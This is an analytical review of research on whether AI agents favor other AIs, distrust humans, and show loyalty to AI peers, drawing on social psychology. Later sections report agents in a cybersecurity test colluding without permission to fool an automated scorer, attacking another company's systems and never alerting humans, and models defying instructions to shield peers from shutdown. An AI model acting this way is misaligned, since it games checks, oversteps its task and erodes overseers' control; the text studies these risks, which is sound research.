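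To show that identity matters in models, an experiment would have to separate the influence of the agent's own group from that of everyone else. In the script where each group favors itself, both groups follow the same rule, so an agent that copies either one will favor its own side. If the in-group split points evenly while the out-group favored itself, self-categorization theory would predict that the agent splits evenly. An agent that copies whatever is common would fall somewhere between an even split and favoritism. Researchers could also let an agent watch the same ten rounds before assigning it to a group. If it copied the norm as strongly as an agent that was a member from the start, identity would explain little of the copying.

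The claim that there is no fixed disposition also needs qualifying. In the first round of a live society, no agent has seen anyone do anything, so the group's behavior can't be what starts the favoritism. If agents only repaid individuals who had been good to them, bonds would form both within and across the two groups, and the pattern would not match the labels. The label must therefore start the favoritism. Three models with almost no label effect, Astra, Sonnet and Opus, also developed almost no favoritism through history. A small label effect isn't always enough, since GPT-4o mini had one of 1.5 points under a stake but a history effect of only 0.7. In models that do take sides, a fairly weak tendency to favor a label may become a strong one as agents watch each other act on it.

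### From color names to "AI" and "human"

Chen's groups all had arbitrary labels, and agents knew only what the log contained about them. A model starts with many more associations with "AI" and "human", including strong norms about how an AI system should treat people. The findings of Barr and colleagues suggest that people may feel freer to discriminate between trivial groups than between nationalities. If so, models that have learned the same norms might favor Blue over Gold and still treat humans fairly. That would fit Wang and colleagues' result, in which agents favored their own group over other agents but not over humans.

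The scripted histories suggest how such restraint could weaken. Suppose a company adds a new agent to a team whose AI reviewers approve code from other agents but keep sending back similar code from humans. If the new agent behaves as Astra did, it could learn from the log to favor other agents too, whether or not it thinks of AI systems as "us". A log of reviewers holding everyone to the same standard should make the new agent fairer. Researchers could test this by replacing the color names in Chen's scripts with "AI" and "human", then repeating the test with the labels hidden to see how much the agent relies on each colleague's record.

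## Distrust of the out-group

An agent could learn from a team's log to favor other agents without thinking any worse of its human colleagues. Premise 3 is that favoritism toward AI systems will bring distrust of humans. In 1906, the sociologist William Graham Sumner made a similar claim about human groups. He wrote that loyalty within a group and contempt for outsiders grow together, since both come from fighting over scarce resources. The psychologist Gordon Allport disagreed in 1954. He thought that attachment to one's own group comes first and is compatible with almost any attitude to outsiders, from mild liking to hatred.

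### Preference without hostility

Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, agreed with Allport, partly because of a survey of 30 ethnic groups that she and Donald Campbell had carried out in East Africa. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and friendliness. But the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero, which suggests that pride in one's own group does not breed dislike of others.

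One of those traits was trustworthiness, though, so almost every group did trust its own members more. Brewer explains that people need to rely on each other to survive, but trusting everybody would be dangerous. A group boundary tells people whom they can trust without knowing them personally. Outsiders don't get this extra trust, but that doesn't mean anyone expects them to lie. Brewer warns that there is only "a fine line" between lacking this trust in outsiders and actively distrusting them. She thinks people may cross it when they have to cooperate with another group, because the missing trust starts to matter then.

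People also seem more willing to withhold good things from outsiders than to impose bad things on them. Amélie Mummendey and Sabine Otten report in *Positive–Negative Asymmetry in Social Discrimination* that people in minimal groups favor their own members when they hand out something pleasant, but not when they hand out something unpleasant. Buhl (1999) pooled 52 results in a meta-analysis and also found more favoritism on positive scales than on negative ones. The difference doesn't always appear. Catherine Amiot and Richard Bourhis report in *Discrimination and the Positive-Negative Asymmetry Effect* that their 257 participants discriminated when handing out both pleasant and unpleasant things.

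A common explanation is that people consider discrimination less acceptable when it hurts someone. That fits the experiment with 410 Americans, who were far more willing to raise their own group's points than to cut the other group's.

On many of Tajfel's matrices, helping one group means taking from the other, so it is hard to tell whether people want to help their own group or hurt the other one. In 2008, Nir Halevy and colleagues introduced a game that separates these motives. Two groups of three play, and each player has some tokens, worth 2 units of money each if kept. A player can put a token into a pool that pays 1 unit to every member of the player's own group, including the player. A second pool pays the same but also takes 1 unit from every member of the other group. Giving a token to either pool costs the player 1 unit on balance and earns the group 3 units instead of 2, so the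 second pool makes sense only for someone who wants to hurt the other group or get further ahead of it. Players put almost all the tokens they gave up into the first pool.

This is milder than what Tajfel found in Bristol, where boys accepted fewer points for their own group to stop the other from getting ahead, though they were only denying the other group a gain. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, had football fans and supporters of political parties play Halevy's game. They added a version in which players chose whether to help the other group as well as their own. These rivals were mostly reluctant to harm each other, but hostility played a larger part when they could express it by withholding help.

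Distrusting someone means withholding belief from them, which is closer to refusing help than to attacking. If withholding belief is like withholding money, distrust should be more common than open hostility in people, and perhaps in models too.

### How people learn what to believe

Turner and his colleagues used the theory of *referent informational influence* to explain how people can come to discount what outsiders say without disliking them. People expect to agree with those who are like them, at least about things they can all see. When members of their own group disagree with them, they begin to doubt their own judgment, and they can remove the doubt by adopting the group's answer. Disagreement from outsiders needs less explanation, because people who differ in one way may well differ in another. The same wrong answer should therefore be more persuasive when it comes from the in-group.

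Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, tested this with a task Solomon Asch made famous in the 1950s. InThinking's teaching page *Abrams et al (1990)* describes the procedure. Psychology students judged which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after hearing three other people answer. These three worked for the experimenters and all gave the same wrong answer on nine of the 18 trials. The experimenters introduced them either as fellow psychology students or as students of ancient history. Some participants answered aloud, while others wrote their answers in private. The table shows how often participants repeated the wrong answer.

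| The other three people | Answers given aloud | Answers written in private |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 58% | 33% |
| Ancient history students | 8% | 26% |

The average over all four conditions was 32 percent. Soffer and colleagues, who based their own experiment on this one, mistakenly treat that figure as a baseline without groups and compare the 58 and 8 percent with it. The figure is still close to the usual rate. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists two recent repeats of Asch's experiment, with rates of 33 and 35.4 percent.

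The difference between the private answers was not statistically significant. If participants had thought that ancient historians were bad judges of lines, they should have discounted the historians' answers in private too. Much of the effect probably came from participants not wanting to disagree with their own group, or agree with outsiders, in front of others. Abrams and colleagues found some support for Turner's account, since participants felt less certain when fellow psychology students contradicted them. With only about a dozen people in each condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest tendency to discount outsiders' answers in private.

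Even when researchers find that people discount an outsider's judgment, the discount can be small. In *Peer influence*, Stallen, Smidts and Sanfey (2013) had 24 people estimate numbers of dots. Their answers matched an in-group member's estimate 67.8 percent of the time and an outsider's 65.4 percent. The participants also said they trusted the in-group more.

### Seven wrong answers from outsiders

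Soffer and colleagues, whose experiment found that models adopted more wrong answers from AI peers, also tested wrong answers from outsiders. The nine tasks ranged from a text version of Asch's line-judgment test to science questions and logic puzzles. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. They scripted the seven peers' answers as single letters with no argument, so the model saw only the answers and the peers' labels.

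The table shows the percentage of these questions on which the models switched to the wrong answer. When nobody had a label, the figure was 13.3 percent. In the last two columns, six of the seven peers belong to one group, and the seventh belongs to the opposite group and gives the correct answer.

| Model's own group / other group | Own group wrong | Other group wrong | Own group wrong, one outsider correct | Other group wrong, one insider correct |
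|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue / Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 22.5% | 2.2% |
| Own model family / GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 21.6% | 3.2% |
| AI / human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 20.0% | 10.2% |

Calling the seven peers "Group Green" reduced their influence by about two thirds, although nothing suggested that Green participants knew less than others. This closely fits the definition of out-group distrust. The GPT label had a similar but weaker effect.

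Calling the peers human had little or no effect. The rate at which models followed them fell from 13.3 to 11.8 percent, which could easily be chance, although the data are also compatible with a drop of about four points. Models did follow seven AI systems more often than seven humans, by 5.6 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in 10,000 experiments. Roughly three quarters of the gap came from extra trust in AI systems and one quarter from reduced trust in humans. This is close to Brewer's account of people, who give their own group extra trust without necessarily thinking badly of anyone else.

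The gap between a Blue and a Green majority was 12 points, much smaller than the corresponding 50-point gap among Abrams's students when they answered aloud, but larger than their 7-point gap in private. The private answers may be the fairer comparison because a model has no reputation to protect among seven scripted peers, even though the prompt resembles a public round of answers.

The majority in the experiment was always wrong, so models that discounted it became more accurate. This makes distrust look like good judgment, but Soffer and colleagues didn't test whether models also ignore outsiders who are right and unanimous.

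### One correct voice against a majority

In Asch's experiments, a single person who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. In language models, one correct peer left conformity almost unchanged, at 14.1 percent, when nobody had a label. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters did slightly better with the correct peer, but five of the smaller ones did worse.

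A correct answer from an ally in the other group made models more likely to follow their own group's wrong one. With a Blue majority, conformity rose from 16.4 to 22.5 percent when one Green participant disagreed. With an AI majority, it rose from 17.4 to 20.0 percent when the dissenter was human. The second result is much less certain because it only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number.

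Self-categorization theory offers an explanation. The answers divide exactly between AI systems and humans when six AI systems agree and the only human disagrees, but not when seven AI systems agree and nobody else answers. In the first case, comparative fit is as high as it can be, so the category "AI system" should become more salient and its members more influential. If the dissenter is another AI system, the division no longer matches the labels, and conformity didn't rise. But the theory also suggests that this dissenter should weaken the majority's influence, and conformity was only slightly lower (16.9 percent, compared with 17.4).

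Safety credentials had larger effects than group labels. Soffer and colleagues described peers as having or lacking safety training or a safety audit. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6 percent of the time when it had such a credential and 6.2 percent when it didn't. When the prompt gave the model the same credential as the majority, the rate was 23.5 percent, and one correct objection from a peer without the credential raised it to 35.8 percent. Passing a safety audit is irrelevant to who is right about a chemistry question. The models also couldn't check the credential, so any agent could gain influence by claiming one.

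Reasoning before answering made most of these effects much smaller. Conformity fell to 6.7 percent without labels. It was 8.1 percent with an AI majority and 7.4 percent with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. A lone human's objection now lowered conformity to the AI majority slightly, to 6.9 percent. The arbitrary groups still mattered, with 8.0 percent conformity to a Blue majority and 4.8 percent to a Green one.

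Relying on reasoning alone to reduce this bias would be risky. Companies often limit reasoning to save money, and earlier research that Soffer and colleagues cite found that reasoning also makes models less willing to accept a correct majority. The extra influence of AI peers, relative to the baseline, fell only from 31 to 21 percent, so reasoning may have reduced conformity in general more than it reduced the bias.

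### Why human answers kept their influence

Soffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models discounted Green participants but not humans. The first is that developers train models to take human input seriously, which could cancel the usual discount on outsiders. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the lack of favoritism over humans in their own experiment. The second is that the models may already have treated unlabeled "participants" as people, so the word "human" would have added no information.

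These explanations have different consequences for premise 3. If training protects humans from the discount, then the discount really is absent, but only because of training that a developer might weaken by accident. If models already took the unlabeled participants to be human, then 13.3 percent is another measurement of how far they follow humans. Any distrust of humans would lower both figures equally, so comparing them could not reveal it.

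An experiment could separate these two explanations by combining the labels. A model in Group Blue would face a wrong majority from Group Green. Depending on the version, the Greens would be described as humans, as AI assistants, or only by their group, as in the original experiment. If training protects humans from out-group distrust, models should follow the human Greens clearly more often than the AI Greens, and more often than the 4.2 percent measured for Greens without a description. If models already assume that participants without a description are human, they should follow the human Greens no more often than the Greens without a description.

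The results suggest that the two explanations can't both be fully right. If models took unlabeled participants to be human, they presumably took the Green ones to be human too, yet discounted them heavily. Deference to humans would then offer little protection once a prompt put those humans in a different group from the model. A company could do this by accident, for instance by telling an agent that it belongs to the security team and labeling every message from the human sales staff "Sales".

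### What models say about trust and how they bet

Models' answers can be misleading when they are asked directly whom they trust. In mid-2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*) asked eight models to rate how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. On a scale from 1 to 100, every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

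For six of the tasks, the researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and asked them to bet $100 on one or the other. One had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The models now favored the algorithm. When the task was to predict how well students would do, for example, they bet on the algorithm about 70 percent of the time, although it was the better choice in only half of the trials.

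Bo and colleagues' statistical analysis implies that the smaller model in each family chose the better predictor about 78 percent of the time when that predictor was the algorithm, but only 31 percent of the time when it was the human. For the larger models, the figures were about 97 and 68 percent. When both predictors were algorithms, the models showed no such bias.

The older models discounted good evidence because it came from a human, which is distrust in the sense used here. This distrust probably had little to do with loyalty to other AI systems. The prompt didn't place the model in any group, and in a variant of the rating task, models trusted an "LLM agent" less than a plain "algorithm". They may just have learned that formulas often predict better than experts do. Brewer similarly argues that people can be prejudiced against a group without feeling attached to one of their own.

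In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average ratings for humans and algorithms were nearly equal, although models rated the algorithm higher more often than before. The models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and their strong bias toward algorithms had shrunk to a slight preference within about a year and a half. Soffer and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025, with at most 72 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for today's leading models either.

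### Predicting a bias and having one

Besides disbelieving outsiders, people may underestimate what outsiders feel, which psychologists call an empathy gap. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) tested four open models for this gap in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*. They told each model to answer as, for example, a white person or a person from Japan. The model then read a short account of someone's experience, such as getting dozens of job rejections, and estimated from 0 to 100 how strongly that person had felt a given emotion. Across 6,050 accounts, they varied the race, nationality or religion of both the assigned identity and the person in the account. The models mostly predicted stronger emotions when the two belonged to the same group.

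With the simplest prompt, the gap in Llama-3.1-8B was between 1.7 and 2.4 standard deviations. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it was 0.7 for race, 0.3 for nationality, and undetectable for religion. These standard deviations measure how much the average estimate varied across pairs of groups, not how much individual estimates varied, so a gap of 2 could amount to very few points out of 100.

In Hou and colleagues' experiment, a model that answers as a white person reading about a Black person's job rejections is predicting how such a reader would react. Real people show empathy gaps, so a prediction that includes one may be accurate. It doesn't show that the model itself cares less about outsiders, just as writing a bigot's thoughts doesn't show that a novelist shares them. The characters were also all human, so the results aren't evidence of how a model that identifies as an AI regards people.

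This would be difficult to test. Researchers could tell a model that it is an AI assistant and have it rate the sadness of humans and of other AI systems. But lower ratings for the AI systems might only reflect doubt about whether they can be sad at all.

### Harm without hostility

The evidence for premise 3 is weak. Models readily give less weight to sources with an arbitrary out-group label, but the one experiment that grouped a model with AI systems and contrasted them with humans found no clear sign that the model gave less weight to human answers. Hu and colleagues found that many models write negatively about "them", but this is not evidence that models distrust humans in particular. A safety argument that assumes models are hostile to people, or even that they disbelieve people, would go beyond these results.

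But extra trust in AI systems can harm people even without distrust of humans. Suppose an AI agent is deciding whether to install a change to a company's software, and the change has a flaw the agent would have noticed on its own. If the rates from Soffer and colleagues applied, the agent would install 174 of 1,000 such changes after several AI reviewers approved them, compared with 118 after humans approved them. The 56 additional flaws would reach the company's software even though no agent wished customers harm. Those rates come from multiple-choice questions, so they are only a rough guide to software review, but the example doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

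Such trust also makes additional reviewers less useful, because each is less likely to catch what the others missed. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of flaws independently, all three miss only 1 flaw in 1,000. But if the second and third tend to trust earlier approvals, and each misses 30 percent of the flaws that got past the reviewers before it, all three miss 9 in 1,000.

Developers who look only for hostile language would miss this problem. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes models write less negatively about outsiders, but the models Soffer and colleagues tested were all instruction-tuned and still treated sources differently depending on their group.

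Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's, so that labels can't affect its first judgment. This works well for votes, but less well when an agent's job is to weigh other people's objections. If a human reviewer notices the flaw after several AI systems have approved the change, the agent has to consider the kind of lone dissent that made matters worse in the experiment. It would be safer to let the human's objection block the change until someone has dealt with it, whatever the agent thinks.

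## Loyalty and sacrifice within a group of AI agents

Premise 4 requires loyalty, which means that an agent knowingly gives something up for the sake of other AI systems. Giving extra weight to another AI system's answer doesn't qualify, because the agent isn't knowingly giving anything up. A loyal agent would be harder to supervise, because it might shield another agent from human overseers or keep working for a group of agents after being instructed to stop.

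### What loyalty looks like in people

One sign of loyalty is staying in a group when leaving would benefit you more. In the 1990s, Naomi Ellemers and colleagues found that people who identified strongly with a low-status group wanted to stay in it, while weak identifiers were more willing to move to a better one. In three later experiments, people had an attractive way out of their group, and strong identifiers again had a stronger desire to stay. This seemed to be mainly because they thought so highly of being members, and less because they wanted to justify what they had already put into the group or believed that members ought not to leave.

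Turner's participants gave up a little money for members of their own minimal group, and people whose identity is fused with a group say they would sacrifice far more for it.

Loyalty can also make people harsh toward their own group. In 1988, José Marques and colleagues described the *black sheep effect*, in which people judge a badly behaved member of their own group more severely than an outsider who behaves just as badly. The usual explanation is that the bad member threatens the group's image, so the others reject that person to protect it. An AI agent might expose a cheating peer if it cared about its group's reputation, but cover for it if it cared about the peer.

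### Betrayal and the price of leaving

Chen tested several of these predictions on the fifteen OpenAI models. After ten ordinary rounds of dividing points, each agent saw an invented continuation of its history, usually five more rounds. It then divided points again, with the option of keeping some, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it identified with each group. Its rating for its own group minus its rating for the other gives a score from −6 to 6.

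In one continuation, two members of the agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. The agent's identification score fell by 3 to 9 points and became negative in every model. In 12 of the 15 models, agents also gave far less to members of their group who had not targeted them. They mostly kept 8 or 9 of the ten points instead of giving them to outsiders. Agents that only watched this happen to a fellow member lost about half as much identification as the victim.

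A harder test of loyalty is whether an agent stands by a group that has done nothing wrong, since few people would stay loyal to a group that turned on them. In another continuation, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. When there were only two groups, leaving meant joining the attackers, and almost no agent said it would leave. Chen then added a neutral third group, and agents running on five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra, still never said they would leave.

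But when Chen let the agents switch groups by giving up 3 of their ten points, all the GPT-4.1 and Astra agents did so. All the GPT-4o agents also switched, although at most 30 percent of them had said they would leave. On several other strong models, between 30 and 72 percent of agents switched. Most of those who left joined the neutral group. In societies where nothing had happened, no agent gave up points to leave on 13 of the 15 models.

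Agents that had declared their loyalty therefore paid to leave a group that had treated them well. The question and the offer may have prompted different behavior, because a model asked whether it would leave may describe what a committed member would say, while a model offered a way out has a practical problem to solve. Either way, a questionnaire would have badly overestimated these agents' loyalty. If the ratings measured the kind of identification that keeps people in a group, agents with high ratings should have been the ones to stay.

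In a separate test, agents did stay with their groups when Chen gave three groups very different amounts of wealth and offered every agent a free move to another group. Agents on eight models never accepted, and on six others at most 10 percent did. Those that stayed mostly said it was because fellow members had returned their favors. This resembles the human result, but staying required little sacrifice because agents kept their own wealth wherever they went and would have gained nothing immediately by joining a richer group.

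An invitation from the richest other group made a big difference for some models. All GPT-4o mini agents and 93 percent of GPT-4o agents accepted it. At most 3 percent of agents accepted on six stronger models, and 2 percent did on the three Claude models. The six stronger models were also among those that favored their group most after ten rounds together. Chen interprets this to mean that an invitation can't draw an agent away from a group that has treated it well.

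After moving to a new group, agents on 14 of the 15 models gave more to a stranger with the new group's label than to one with the old group's label. On three of these 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, 79 to 89 percent of agents still said they preferred the old group.

No model's agents punished a former member for leaving, though people often mind when someone leaves their group. In *Group reactions to loyal and disloyal high status members*, Van Vugt and Chang (2006) found in three experiments that people thought less of members who left for personal gain, especially high-status members. Leaving harmed the group in those experiments, whereas an agent that left one of Chen's groups took no points from the remaining members, who therefore had less reason to object.

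### Why a reprimand repairs more than an apology

Chen also tested what could restore an agent's identification with its group after the group had mistreated it. Depending on the society, the offenders apologized, the offenders returned the points they had taken, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. The table shows the identification score fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended.

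| Model | Nothing | Apology | Points returned | Reprimand by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| o4-mini | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. It also restored the most generosity. In Terra, in-group members led outsiders by 2.3 points when nothing happened, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. Chen sees this as further evidence that agents follow group norms, because a reprimand shows them what the group stands for.

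The agent may instead have been judging each member by its own conduct. The two offenders apologized and returned the points, but the reprimand came from the members who had gone along with them, and an agent judging individuals would also think better of those members once they spoke up. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having only one bystander criticize the offenders. An agent responding to a norm would then treat the silent bystanders better too, whereas an agent judging individuals would treat only the critic better.

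The offenders themselves gained little, and in the stronger models their victims still gave them almost nothing, whichever remedy Chen tried. People can be unforgiving too. *Exemplary Self-Discipline, Leniency towards Others* gives some evidence that people are less willing to rebuild trust with an offender from their own group than with one from another group. Chen's repair test included only offenders from the agent's own group, so it doesn't show whether agents make the same distinction.

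### When a member cheats

To look for a black sheep effect, Chen had an agent see a member of its own group get caught cheating. The agent had no quarrel with this member. In other versions, the cheat belonged to the other group. On 14 of the 15 models, agents then gave almost nothing to the cheat from their own group. They hardly changed how they treated the group's other members, even though agents on all the models reported less pride in the group and agents on most models reported identifying with it less.

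Agents were not harsher on cheats from their own group than on cheats from the other group. Some of the smaller models, along with o3, were more lenient, giving their own group's cheat 1 to 4.3 points more. Chen concludes that these agents show no black sheep effect. This holds for the lenient models, but many of the others gave cheats almost nothing, so they could hardly have given their own group's cheat less.

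The effect is also not fully dependable in humans. Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015), in *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, put 52 students in minimal groups and had them play a game in which one player behaved aggressively. The students rated an aggressive member of their own group more negatively than an aggressive outsider, but they did not retaliate more against the member of their own group. Chen measured what agents did with their points, so the lack of extra punishment in that study is consistent with the students' behavior.

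*The black sheep effect*, a paper on how people judge a misbehaving robot on their own side, describes an experiment in which people punished members of their own group more harshly than outsiders for unfairness over money. It is less clear whether social identity causes this harshness. In *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026) found that people judged members of their group who broke pandemic rules more harshly than members who followed them, but found no evidence that social identity influenced these judgments. People may simply dislike rule-breakers, so an agent that punished a cheating peer wouldn't necessarily be protecting its group's image.

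Chen also let agents give up one point to disown the cheat publicly. At least 96 percent of agents did so on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The Claude models varied much more. All the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents gave up the point, compared with 12 percent of Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents and none of the Claude Opus 5.5 agents.

The agents' responses also depended on what the rest of the group said about the cheat. When the group condemned the cheat, only 67 percent of GPT-4.1 agents paid to do the same, perhaps because the group had already done it for them. When the group excused the cheat, the figure fell to 44 percent in GPT-4.1, 42 percent in GPT-4o and 8 percent in o3. An agent running on one of these models might object to a peer's misconduct when alone but not when the other agents excuse it.

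### The Hugging Face incident

Agents have also made sacrifices outside experiments designed to study loyalty. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated without permission, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

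The agents were supposed to work alone. The test's designers estimated that many of the agents' tasks were impossible to solve as intended, though they had not meant to include any like that. The agents believed that an automated scorer would decide whether they passed, and they looked for a way to fool it. Within hours of finding each other, they had begun to behave like an organization. They divided up the work, gave each other assignments, and agreed on messages for claiming a job or stopping another agent's plan.

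Agents called each other "peers" and the whole group a "collective". They shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and some left notes for others as their own run was ending. Only a few agents explicitly traded favors. Wijk and colleagues also saw little free riding, in which agents leave the shared work to others and concentrate on their own task.

Some agents ran tests that could ruin their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One agreed to a risky test, announced it and never reported back. The others concluded that it was permanently gone and warned everyone not to try the same thing. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little time left and sometimes pressured them. When one agent tried to postpone a test it had promised to run, another wrote "please honor commit" and argued that the result would save hundreds. The reluctant agent, which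 had earlier written "We should obey collective," reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead, and apparently did.

Agents in the group could also restrain one another. One agent asked the others whether it should email a stranger to request access to private data. Another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea. But the group much more often made misconduct easier. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Like Chen's agents whose group had excused a cheat, it seems to have taken its peers' conduct as permission.

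Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several motives. The classifiers found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 25 were following an assignment. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning a favor. These categories can overlap, because an agent might have wanted information about the scorer for itself or for everyone. The researchers didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

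All the transcripts together contain only 3 to 6 cases in which an agent considered alerting humans to what was happening, and no agent did so. One thought it wasn't part of its task, and others saw no way of contacting anyone. Some took their concerns to the other agents instead. This silence is alarming, but it is weak evidence of loyalty. A loyal agent would think of reporting its peers and decide against it for their sake, but nearly all these agents apparently never thought of it.

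### How much the volunteers gave up

The risky tests are the strongest evidence of sacrifice, but many volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had come across an answer in a way they expected the scorer to penalize, so they assumed they would fail anyway. One agent with a lot of working time left hesitated to end its run for a test. Others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

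A sacrifice is stronger evidence that an agent cares about others when the agent has more to lose. Suppose an agent can give up its own chance of passing to volunteer for a test that would raise the chance for each of 300 other agents by a tenth of a percentage point, or 0.3 expected passes in total. An agent with a 2 percent chance of passing should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at least 7 percent as much as its own, since 0.02 ÷ 0.3 is about 0.07. An agent with a 50 percent chance would have to value another agent's pass about 1.7 times as much as its own. Most volunteers seem to have been closer to the 2 percent case.

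At least one agent that thought it still had a good chance made the opposite choice. It had invented a type of test that sent the other agents information about the scorer, and had prepared to run one itself. Shortly before submitting its work, it removed the test because it estimated that the test was more likely to spoil its own result than to do any good.

### Identity, a shared problem or learned teamwork

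Social identity theory can explain much of this behavior. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of the same research model, and many faced the same difficulty, so they were similar and shared a common fate. They talked about a collective, adopted its norms and made sacrifices for it. But if they identified with a group, it was probably the agents they were working with rather than AI systems in general. They were trying to fool a scorer that they believed was also an AI model. They also did not trust every agent that wrote to them. After one agent accidentally posed as another, several began to sign their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

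The agents' frequent use of "we" is also poor evidence of a group identity, because in their written reasoning they often used "we" and "our" for a single agent. For instance, the agent that hesitated to end its run contrasted what "team" would gain with the loss of "our chance", by which it meant its own chance.

A simpler explanation is that the agents cooperated because they had the same problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. If the agents had sought each other out because they were all AI systems, those with solvable tasks should have joined the discussions much more often.

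A shared problem explains why these agents came together, but not why they did so little free riding. An agent that cared only about its own score would have done best to let others take the risks and then use what they found. Self-interest is an especially poor explanation for help given at the very end of a run, when the helper could no longer benefit from anything it got in return.

Training may fill this gap. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams using a special tool, and in those settings helping another agent helps with their shared task. The company found that some agents had also learned during training to communicate through unintended channels, and that training had reinforced this. It believes the habit grew out of the official teamwork. An agent with such a habit might keep helping its teammates even when each has a separate task. Models are also trained on many human stories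 about promises, teams and self-sacrifice, which could explain some of the dramatic language.

Together, a shared problem and learned teamwork can explain most of what happened without any attachment to AI systems as a group. But they don't rule out such an attachment. In people too, working toward a common goal is one way strangers become a group.

The incident can't settle the question because it had no control group. Nobody gave similar agents solvable tasks to see whether they helped each other as much. The transcripts came mostly from agents that had used the shared channel, so they contain little evidence about any that could have joined but didn't. No human was asking for help alongside the agents, so nobody knows whether the agents would have treated a person as a peer. In an experiment, a human user and another company's agents could also ask for help with the same problem. If the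 agents took equal risks for all of them, a habit of teamwork would be the best explanation. If they took risks only for other AI systems, the case for premise 4 would be much stronger.

There was also no clear evidence of hostility to humans. The agents did harm a company run by people, and many knew the attack was outside their task. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly tried to deceive automated checks, and reasoned only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. These findings are uncertain because the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of the transcripts, and some of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. They warn that the model made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was analyzing.

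### Protecting another model from shutdown

In controlled experiments reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models ordinary tasks that, if completed honestly, would lead to another model being shut down. All eight sometimes went against their instructions to protect the other model. They did so more often, at rates of up to 99 percent, when they had read that the other model had been cooperative, but they sometimes protected an uncooperative one too.

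In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, says that the prompts never mentioned protecting the other model. The models learned about their relationship with it from documents they came across during the task. Simple obedience is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models may still have been role-playing. A model that reads about a trusted colleague facing shutdown may recognize a familiar story and continue it.

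The effect of the relationship resembles Chen's finding that the stronger models rewarded agents that had treated them well, even when those agents belonged to the other group. Loyalty to AI systems as a class should depend less on how a particular system had behaved. Protecting uncooperative models might be loyalty of this kind, since they had done little to earn it, but a model might also be reluctant to let its own actions harm anyone or anything, AI or not.

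An independent replication tested this possibility. Using five of the original models, it mostly confirmed that they protected cooperative peers more, although the rates sometimes differed considerably from the original study's. The researchers then gave four models a version in which the peer was a human employee who would be fired. The models protected the human about as often as they had protected the AI system, with no statistically significant difference.

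This is the most direct evidence on premise 4, and it counts against a special loyalty to AI systems. But with around 50 runs in each condition, the replication could have missed a moderate difference. Being shut down and being fired are also hard to compare. Equal protection would mean that a model cares less about the AI system if it thinks being shut down is much worse than being fired, but surprisingly much if it thinks an AI system can't be harmed at all.

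Another comparison could replace the peer with something valuable that is neither a person nor an AI system, such as the only copy of a research archive that the model had found useful. If the model broke its instructions to save the archive as well, it might have a general aversion to permanent losses. If it protected people and AI systems but not the archive, it would seem to treat both as colleagues. Only a model that protected AI systems more than it protected people or the archive would show the loyalty that premise 4 describes.

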